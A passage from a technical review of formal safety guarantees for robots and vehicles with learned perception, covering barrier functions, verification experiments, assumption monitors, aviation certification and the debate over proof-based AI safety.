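At an estimated 6 m, the speed falls from 4 to 3.5 m/s. The robot now stops exactly 2 m from the wall if the sensor always reads 0.5 m too high, and 3 m away if it always reads 0.5 m too low.

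The term L_b|u| matters when the effect of a command depends on something uncertain, such as the heading. If the robot drives at an angle θ to the perpendicular, it approaches the wall at u cos θ. A heading error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) changes cos θ by at most 0.1, which adds 0.1u to the margin. A robot driving parallel to the wall has no speed limit with perfect sensing, but with both errors, a robot that seems to be driving parallel to the wall and 2.6 m from it may go no faster than 1 m/s.

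Dean and colleagues tested the robust filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch, the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it under the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 images from a fixed camera estimated the pitch and position. But the largest error in the camera run with the robust filter was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the guarantee did not strictly cover that run.

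The derivation is a proof, but Dean and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants for the simulation. They took the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss a steeper slope between those points. The theory also assumes that a single measurement determines the whole state, so it does not cover a camera that cannot show speed.

### A barrier function learned on LiDAR scans

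A barrier function of the robot's position has the obstacle positions built into it, so it becomes invalid when the obstacles move. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*, define h on the LiDAR scan instead. Their function is the distance to the nearest point in the scan, minus a required clearance and a correction from a neural network. With the sign convention used here, each control step must satisfy

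h(next scan) ≥ αh(current scan), with α between 0 and 1.

The controller predicts the next scan by shifting and rotating the current points according to each possible command. This needs no map, but the prediction leaves out surfaces that come into view only after the robot moves.

A learned Lyapunov function of the distance and direction to the goal guides the robot. If no command both keeps the robot safe and brings it closer to the goal, the controller stops requiring progress toward the goal and moves randomly around the obstacle. It resumes its approach once the Lyapunov function falls below its value at the point where the robot got stuck. Dawson and colleagues prove that this procedure is safe and eventually reaches the goal, provided that a safe path exists and both learned functions are valid.

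They checked the barrier condition at 100,000 random states and found a permitted command at every one, but acknowledge that this "falls short of a formal proof" that the functions are valid. The test alone gives 95% confidence that the condition fails in at most about 0.003% of states drawn the same way. Any failures could still be concentrated in one kind of place, such as narrow gaps.

With the learned controller, the robot never collided in 500 simulated environments, and it reached the goal within ten seconds in 93.2% of them. A conventional controller that replanned its path at every step avoided collisions in 99.6% and reached the goal in 90.4%. The safety difference is two environments, too few to show that the learned controller is safer. However, the learned controller needed only 18 milliseconds of computation, compared with 102 for the conventional one.

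Dawson and colleagues also ran the controller on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which avoided an obstacle thrown into its path. The theory does not model sensor noise and assumes that no obstacle is thin enough to fit between neighbouring rays. The TurtleBot's 32 rays are 20 cm apart at a distance of 1 m.

### A barrier function with a proved distance

In Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano (2026), *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes*, the barrier function comes from a formula and needs no training. The input is a point cloud, a set of observed points on the obstacles' surfaces. With the settings in their simulation, the barrier at a position p is

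h(p) = 1 − 2 Σ wᵢ exp(−rᵢ²/(2ℓ²)),

where rᵢ is the distance to point i. The weights wᵢ add up to one and strongly favour the nearest point. Around a single point, h is zero at a distance of 1.18ℓ, so the width ℓ determines how far away the robot stays. Zarabini and colleagues prove how large ℓ must be to guarantee a chosen distance from the whole surface, including the parts between observed points.

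The simulated robot had a radius of 15 cm and had to keep its body at least 15 cm from obstacles. The filter controls a point 15 cm ahead of the robot's centre. The table shows how far this point has to stay from the nearest observed point.

| Reason | Distance |
|---|---|
| Required clearance | 0.15 m |
| Robot's radius and offset of the controlled point | 0.30 m |
| Obstacles moving at up to 0.19 m/s while a scan is in use (0.84 s) | 0.16 m |
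| Gaps between observed points | 0.28 m |
| Smoothing between points | 0.01 m |
| Total | 0.90 m |

The controlled point can pass only through gaps at least about 1.8 m wide, although the robot and its clearance would fit through a 60 cm gap. Smoothing and uncertainty about the obstacles account for half of the total distance.

The robot kept the required distance in simulations with three values of γ. The proof assumes that the observed points cover every obstacle surface, including the far sides. An overhead camera provides this coverage in the simulation, but a LiDAR on the robot would not. Zarabini and colleagues also assume that the robot's position is known exactly and that the filter always finds a permitted command.

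A robot exploring a building cannot meet the coverage assumption, because most of the building is still unmapped. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (Paudel, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats the edge of the mapped area as a source of collision risk and limits the robot's movement towards it. An adaptive gain relaxes this limit where the robot can collect a lot of information. In a barrier condition, a larger gain γ lets a robot approach a boundary faster but not cross it. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) presents a filter that adapts robust barrier functions during operation. *CBF-based Probabilistic Safe Navigation under Unknown Nonlinear Obstacle Dynamics* (2026) simulates its filter with both uncertain measurements and obstacles that move in unknown ways.

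### Planning where perception works

Unlike a filter, which reacts to the current reading, a planner can avoid places where the readings will be poor. In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) train a network to estimate the state variables visible in an image and use an observer to infer the rest, such as speed. They then apply contraction theory, which gives conditions under which different trajectories converge.

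Let D be the distance between the planned and the true state, and E the distance between the true and the estimated state. Chou and colleagues show that

dD/dt ≤ −λ_D D + L·E + w_D and dE/dt ≤ −λ_E E + w_E.

The rates λ_D and λ_E measure how fast the controller and the observer reduce these distances. L limits how much a wrong estimate can disturb the control. The term w_D covers errors in the model of the motion, and w_E covers those errors plus perception error. For their car, λ_D = 2.5, λ_E = 0.6 and L = 3.28. With constant disturbances, E settles at no more than 1.67w_E, and D at no more than 1.31E + 0.4w_D. (Each distance uses its own weighting of the state variables, so these are not metres.)

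Solving the inequalities gives a tube around the plan that contains the true state. The planner builds a path from random short segments and keeps a segment only if its tube avoids all obstacles and stays in a trusted domain, where the perception error bound, controller and observer are all valid.

The table shows how many simulated runs left the computed tube.

| System | Runs | Full method | Without the trusted domain | Assuming perfect estimates |
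|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 48 × 48 pixel colour and depth images | 150 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Planar quadrotor, 48 × 48 pixel colour images | 150 | 0 | 61 | 142 |

Leaving the tube does not always cause a crash, but some of these runs crashed. In a third task, a robot arm had to determine the orientation of an object in its grip to within 0.1 radians. By moving the object to where perception was more accurate, it succeeded in all 100 trials, while an arm that stayed still succeeded in seven.

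The guarantee is statistical because Chou and colleagues estimate the perception error bound and L from samples. Their estimates exceed the true values with a chosen probability only as the number of samples approaches infinity. The method also requires a known obstacle layout, and average planning times ranged from 45 seconds to 6 minutes. They tested it only in simulation.

### From an observation back to the possible states

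A perception contract gives the estimates that a true state may produce. During operation, the controller has the estimate but not the true state. An inverse perception contract gives the set of true states that could have produced that estimate. For the wall sensor with an error of ±0.5 m, it maps an estimate of 6 m to all distances from 5.5 to 6.5 m.

In their quadcopter study, Sun and colleagues train a small network to produce such sets for the position of a landing pad. The network takes the drone's state and the camera's estimate of the pad's position, and outputs an ellipsoid. They train it on 5,000 measurements from real flights, with a loss that penalises both large ellipsoids and ellipsoids that miss the true position.

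To land safely, the drone must switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high on the pad. If the ellipsoid fits into such a box, the drone lands. Otherwise it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. The real drone landed safely in all ten runs, whereas the same procedure failed in nine of ten when it relied on the first estimate. With only ten successful runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

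The ellipsoids missed the drone's true position in 0.19% of test measurements. (The stated test size is about 300 measurements, so one miss would be 0.33%, and the 0.19% figure cannot come from a single test of that size.) Most of the perception error came from a time lag between the camera and the motion-capture system that measured the drone's position. When Sun and colleagues increased the lag beyond that in the training data, the miss rate rose to 11.05%.

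They also derive a theoretical limit on the miss rate, but it is probably too loose to be useful. One of its terms grows with the square root of the number of network weights divided by the number of measurements. With about 10,000 weights and 5,000 measurements, this term is about 17 times a factor that depends on the network and the loss, so the limit would exceed 100% unless that factor were below 0.06.

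### Acting on the riskiest possible state

The cruise-control correction by Miao and colleagues also uses an inverse contract, and passes the riskiest state in the set to the ordinary controller. In the wall example, the riskiest state is the shortest possible distance, 5.5 m. The ordinary rule then allows 5.5 − 2 = 3.5 m/s, the same speed that the measurement-robust barrier function allows.

A Bayesian neural network produces the set of possible states. It draws new random weights for each evaluation, so each one gives another possible state. In tests on new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

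The safety proof requires a correct set, and it also requires that a command that is safe for the riskiest state in the set be safe for every less risky one. This is plausible for the distance to the car ahead, because braking hard enough for the shortest distance is also enough for a longer one. It can fail for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge brings it closer to the other. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk formula by trial and error and did not prove that the formula meets this requirement.

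The 54 simulated scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering rules. Every scenario was safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and it lengthened the drives by an average of 2.8% compared with perfect perception.

Nine of these 12 failures involved one steering rule and none involved another, although the weather and roads were the same. This suggests that the failures depend on the steering rule as well as on incomplete conformance, perhaps because the rule determines which states the car visits.

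### When the margin leaves no permitted command

With larger error bounds, a controller must drive the robot more slowly and keep it farther from obstacles. If the wall sensor's error were ±1.5 m, the permitted speed at an estimated distance of 6 m would be 2.5 m/s, and the robot could stop as far as 5 m from the wall.

With two walls, there may be no permitted command. Suppose the robot is between parallel walls 4.5 m apart and must stay at least 2 m from both. Let u be its speed toward the first wall and d̂ its estimated distance from that wall. With an error of ±0.5 m, the first wall requires u ≤ d̂ − 2.5, and the second requires u ≥ d̂ − 2. No speed satisfies both, even though a robot that is safe now could stay safe by standing still. The conditions rule out standing still because the error margin also covers true positions less than 2 m from a wall, which a robot that has stayed safe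 cannot occupy.

For each state, Dean and colleagues calculate the largest sensing error at which a single barrier function still permits at least one command. The result shows where the perception system needs more training images. In their error model, one part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby images, so halving it takes four times as many images. The calculation assumes that commands can be arbitrarily large, so a system with limited motor power may tolerate less error.

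If the conditions still conflict, Dean and colleagues let the controller violate the barrier condition for a large penalty. The controller then always finds a command, but safety is no longer guaranteed. Dawson and colleagues' controller can detect that no safe command exists and switch to a fail-safe mode, which the designer still has to provide. Sun and colleagues' quadcopter moves closer and measures again, although the next measurement is not guaranteed to be more accurate.

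Another approach is to train the controller so that its safety can be proved over a longer time horizon. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, do this for machines whose equations of motion are unknown. They train a model of the motion, bound its prediction error using conformal prediction, and compute which states the machine could reach given that error. The training loss rewards task performance and penalises reachable states that are close to unsafe ones. Training starts with a short horizon and extends it when the proof succeeds or after a fixed number of rounds.

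On the pole-balancing task CartPole, the resulting policy had a useful safety guarantee for at least 50 steps, compared with about 20 for policies from other training methods. The guarantee is probabilistic. Ma and colleagues allow a 10% failure rate for the prediction bounds and test 2,000 starting states. Even if all of them pass, the formula guarantees a safety probability of only 83%.

Two competing methods matched the guarantees of Ma and colleagues' policies on drone tasks, but only because the drones trained with those methods had learned to stay in place. A long safety horizon is therefore informative only alongside a measure of task performance. Ma and colleagues' policies also receive the exact state, so their guarantee covers errors in the motion model but not in sensing.

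## How far a proof about the model holds for the real machine

The guarantees described so far apply to mathematical models. The most direct test of such a guarantee on a physical machine is still Ivanov and colleagues' 2019 experiment with their racing car.

### The racing car in a real hallway

They drove all 12 of their 21-ray controllers in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each controller made ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. This is weaker than the requirement in the proofs, that the car stay at least 0.3 m from the walls.

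| Controller | Verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 2 × 64 units, no. 1 | yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 2 × 64 units, no. 2 | yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 2 × 64 units, no. 3 | no | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128 units, no. 1 | no | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128 units, no. 2 | no | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128 units, no. 3 | no | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
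| TD3, five controllers | yes | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, 2 × 128 units, no. 3 | no (verifier crashed) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, 91% of all runs were safe. Verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and unverified ones in 90%, so the figures don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance in this setting. The high overall rate suggests that the LiDAR model was fairly accurate without reflections. Even so, six of the 70 runs with verified controllers ended in a crash, which the proofs rule out. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in the covered hallway to LiDAR faults they could not completely eliminate.

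With the surfaces uncovered, safety depended far more on the training algorithm than on whether the controller had been verified. TD3 controllers were safe in 90% of runs and DDPG controllers in 37%. Verified DDPG controllers were safe in 2 of 20 runs, and unverified ones in 20 of 40.

The cause was the missing rays described earlier. Shiny surfaces deflect these rays, and the sensor reports them at its maximum range. In the earlier hallway example, a ray that should read 1.25 m just before the corner would read 5 m. The network's input can then resemble the opening of the next hallway. The ray formula never produces such a scan from that position, so the proof doesn't cover the car's response to it.

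Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five LiDAR rays at random near the turn. Four controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real uncovered hallway, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 runs, so the simulated ranking roughly matched the real one. None of the training algorithms in the study produced a controller that withstood the fault.

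### The assumptions behind a guarantee

Missing rays violated one of the many assumptions behind the proof. In their survey of 104 papers, Li and colleagues sort such assumptions into 14 types, including physical dynamics, sensing, the environment, timing and the starting states. The table applies some of these types to the racing car. Its last row combines neural components with "utility components", the survey's term for the outside tools a guarantee depends on.

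| Type | What the racing-car proof assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The tyres don't slip sideways and the throttle is constant | A wet floor or a weak battery |
| Sensor | Every ray returns the exact distance, up to 5 m | Shiny surfaces, mixed readings at corners |
| Environment | Straight, empty hallways with walls where the map puts them | An open door, a person |
| Starting states | The car starts within a 20 cm range | Careless placement |
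| Timing | The controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds | A delay in processing the scan |
| Software | The car runs the same network that the verifier analysed, and the verifier has no faults | Different rounding on the car's computer, a bug in the verifier |

Some assumptions simplify the model so that verification tools can handle it. Ivanov and colleagues set the slip angle to zero because most verifiers of such systems could not handle the inverse tangent in its formula. They checked that this made little difference at low speed.

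In the survey, 35.5% of the labels concerned the mathematical form of the model, and another 14.3% how closely the model matches the machine. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on sensor noise, missing readings and delay, and report how the guarantee changes when those limits are relaxed. They cite as a good example a 2021 study by Yang and Ozay, which proves safety if at most a fixed number of measurements are missing in any window of a given length.

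A similar condition for the racing car might allow up to five of the 21 rays to be missing from any scan. Each scan could then have any of 27,896 patterns of missing rays, and the proof would have to cover all of them at each of the 70 control steps. The condition would also be hard to check while the car is driving, because a missing ray gives the same reading as a long open hallway.

### Monitors that watch the assumptions

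A monitor estimates during operation whether an assumption of the proof still holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines several of these estimates. Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, and the monitors estimate that they hold with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The proof guarantees safety whenever both hold, so the probability of safety is at least 0.72, provided the monitors don't overestimate these probabilities. It can be higher, because the machine may stay safe even when an assumption fails.

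The simulated tests used Mountain Car and an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The vehicle must always be able to stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One of the two monitors tracks many candidate positions and headings and calculates the share that lies in the region where the proof succeeded. The other tests whether the last four observations fit the model of the motion and the sensor. Each run with the underwater vehicle had a 33% chance of a jammed fin, which violates the model.

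When the assumptions failed, the car reached its goal in time in only 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%. Ruchkin and colleagues measure how well a monitor predicts safety by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen safe case higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would give 0.5. The product of the two estimates reached 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the underwater vehicle, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for the better single monitor. A method that learned from joint data on monitors and assumptions reached 0.92 for the underwater vehicle.

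The scores were less reliable as probabilities. Ruchkin and colleagues divided the scale into ten equal parts and found that, in both case studies, the product overstated the chance of safety by 18 percentage points in the worst part. They suggest using such a monitor as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

The system also needs a way to respond to a warning. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes. Detecting the problem does not determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. If the proof no longer applies, the chosen response needs separate evidence that it is safe.

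### Searching for failures in a better simulator

Before deployment, researchers can look for failures that a proof missed because its camera model was too simple. Random simulation is poor at finding rare failures, as the ACAS Xu collisions showed. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) therefore treats the search as a reachability problem. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extends this method to several lighting and weather conditions. Its example is the taxiing aircraft in the X-Plane simulator, with full-colour images.

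Let l(x) be the distance from the aircraft to the edge of the runway, with a negative sign once the aircraft is off it. The method calculates

V(x) = the smallest value of l that the aircraft reaches in the next ten seconds.

An aircraft that starts in state x leaves the runway if V(x) is zero or less. Calculating V by simulation would require rendering new images at every step of every run. Instead, the method renders one image for each of about a million sampled states and conditions and records the controller's command. It then trains a neural network to represent V, using a differential equation that relates V at each state to V at neighbouring states. The whole computation took about 15 hours, while simulating a million complete runs would have taken an estimated 70 days.

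The search found that in the morning, from some positions, the perception network mistakes a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steers the aircraft off it. At night the marking is too dark to see, so the aircraft stays on the runway. Elsewhere along the runway, darkness hides the centreline, so the aircraft fails only at night. Clouds made little difference, because the controller averages and shrinks each image before using it.

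These findings bear on proofs that use an image generator, such as the taxiing proof by Katz and colleagues, which covers only images that resemble a 200 m stretch of one runway. If the generator never produces a misleading marking, the proof does not cover that danger. A failure found by the search is easy to confirm by replaying it in the simulator. But finding no failure does not prove safety, because the network only approximates V and the simulator is itself a model.

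Chakraborty and colleagues also compared these failures with the network's perception errors. In some states the network made large errors that the aircraft later corrected, while in others small errors grew until the aircraft left the runway. A monitor that checks only perception error would therefore raise false alarms in the first case and miss the failures in the second.

They used the search results to train a failure detector, which classifies each camera image as safe or likely to lead to a failure. The training images showed three runways in the morning and at night, and the test images showed these runways and two new ones in the evening. They used conformal prediction to set a threshold that should catch 99.5% of failure images, and the detector caught 99.2% on average. On one of the new runways it caught 99.9% in both kinds of weather, but classified only 70 to 72% of all images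 correctly, so it often raised false alarms. The conformal guarantee doesn't extend to new runways, because their images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. The detector did poorly on failures caused by yellow lines, which none of the training runways had. The test labels also came from the approximate V, so the percentages measure agreement with the search rather than with the aircraft's true behaviour.

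One of the fallback controllers reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flags an image. This lowered the share of states that lead off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. Some of the failures may have been delayed rather than prevented, because the analysis covers only ten seconds. The complete system runs at 25 images a second, so the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s if every image were flagged.

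### What regulators accept

Aviation has a detailed process for approving software, but much of it doesn't suit neural networks. For example, regulators normally want tests that exercise every part of a program, but almost any single input exercises all of a network's units. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In December 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

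Aviation assigns components an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the consequences would be minor. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the first edition of the standard is limited to levels C and D. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also excludes learned components at levels A and B for now, and accepts only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. The racing car's controllers would not qualify at any level, because they were trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

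EASA is also preparing binding rules. Its proposal 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and a second proposal in 2026 was to apply them to individual areas of aviation. EASA took comments on a new version of its technical guidance until 12 August 2026. In September, EASA (2026) described its approach as human-centred and risk-based.

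Existing guidance requires evidence about a learned component's data, training and finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants must test performance on independent data, give a numerical bound on how well the network generalises, and show that it tolerates small changes in its input and that moving it to the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade its behaviour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts more weight on the finished network than on how it was developed. It asks for figures for the expected error, the confidence in the output and the sensitivity to input changes. Its first example was a level D function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot.

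Formal proofs are not yet an established route to approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of networks among the methods "being explored" as acceptable evidence. A robustness proof could help meet the requirement on small input changes, and a conformal bound resembles the requested bound on generalisation. A closed-loop proof matches the requirements less closely because it depends on a sensor model that the applicant would have to justify separately.

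The research base is also small. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) found 181 relevant papers from 2007 to 2024, of which only 31 applied formal methods to a robot with a learned component. It also reports a gap between how far formal results can be trusted and what regulators expect.

The main evidence about the safety of autonomous cars comes from driving them on the road. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, but doesn't require any particular kind of proof. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

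Statistical evidence from road driving needs no observation model, because the sensors were exposed to real glare, rain and traffic. But it averages over the conditions in which the cars drove, so it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in any particular one. It can also be collected only once the cars are on the road. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement of less than one accident per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million hours of driving without an accident.

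### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs about a model of the world to make advanced AI in general safe. In this design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the machines in this report, the world model consists of the law of motion f, the observation model h and the permitted conditions Ξ. The specification consists of the unsafe set A and the goal set G.

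Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that its conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. In his view, the most serious threats from AI involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model well enough and whose initial state nobody could measure in enough detail. Leahy and colleagues similarly note that a robot's designers cannot model aspects of the environment they don't know about.

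The research on sensors offers one reply to Dickson. A world model only has to include the real observation among those it allows, not predict what the sensor will report. For instance, a proof based on a perception contract holds for any image whose estimate satisfies the contract. Explicit assumptions also make failures easier to trace. After the crashes in the hallway, researchers could identify the false assumption, reproduce the fault in simulation and, four years later, include a version of the fault in a proof.

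However, the difficulty of that correction supports Dickson. Even though the hallway was empty and its dimensions were known, the original model left out the fault that caused most of the crashes. Adding one learned pattern of missing rays greatly increased the computing time needed to verify a single turn, and the new proof doesn't cover other patterns. The problem is worse for cameras, because the only evidence that a real camera stays within the model's limits comes from tests on sampled images. In the automated-landing study, some estimates broke the contract even in new runs of the same simulator.

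On this evidence, Dickson's objection is convincing for open environments but much weaker for controlled ones. An operator can restrict where a machine works or change the surroundings to fit the model, as Ivanov and colleagues did when they covered the shiny surfaces. This is practical in a warehouse or on a marked taxiway, but it would not help with a threat such as an engineered virus, where the environment is the whole human population.
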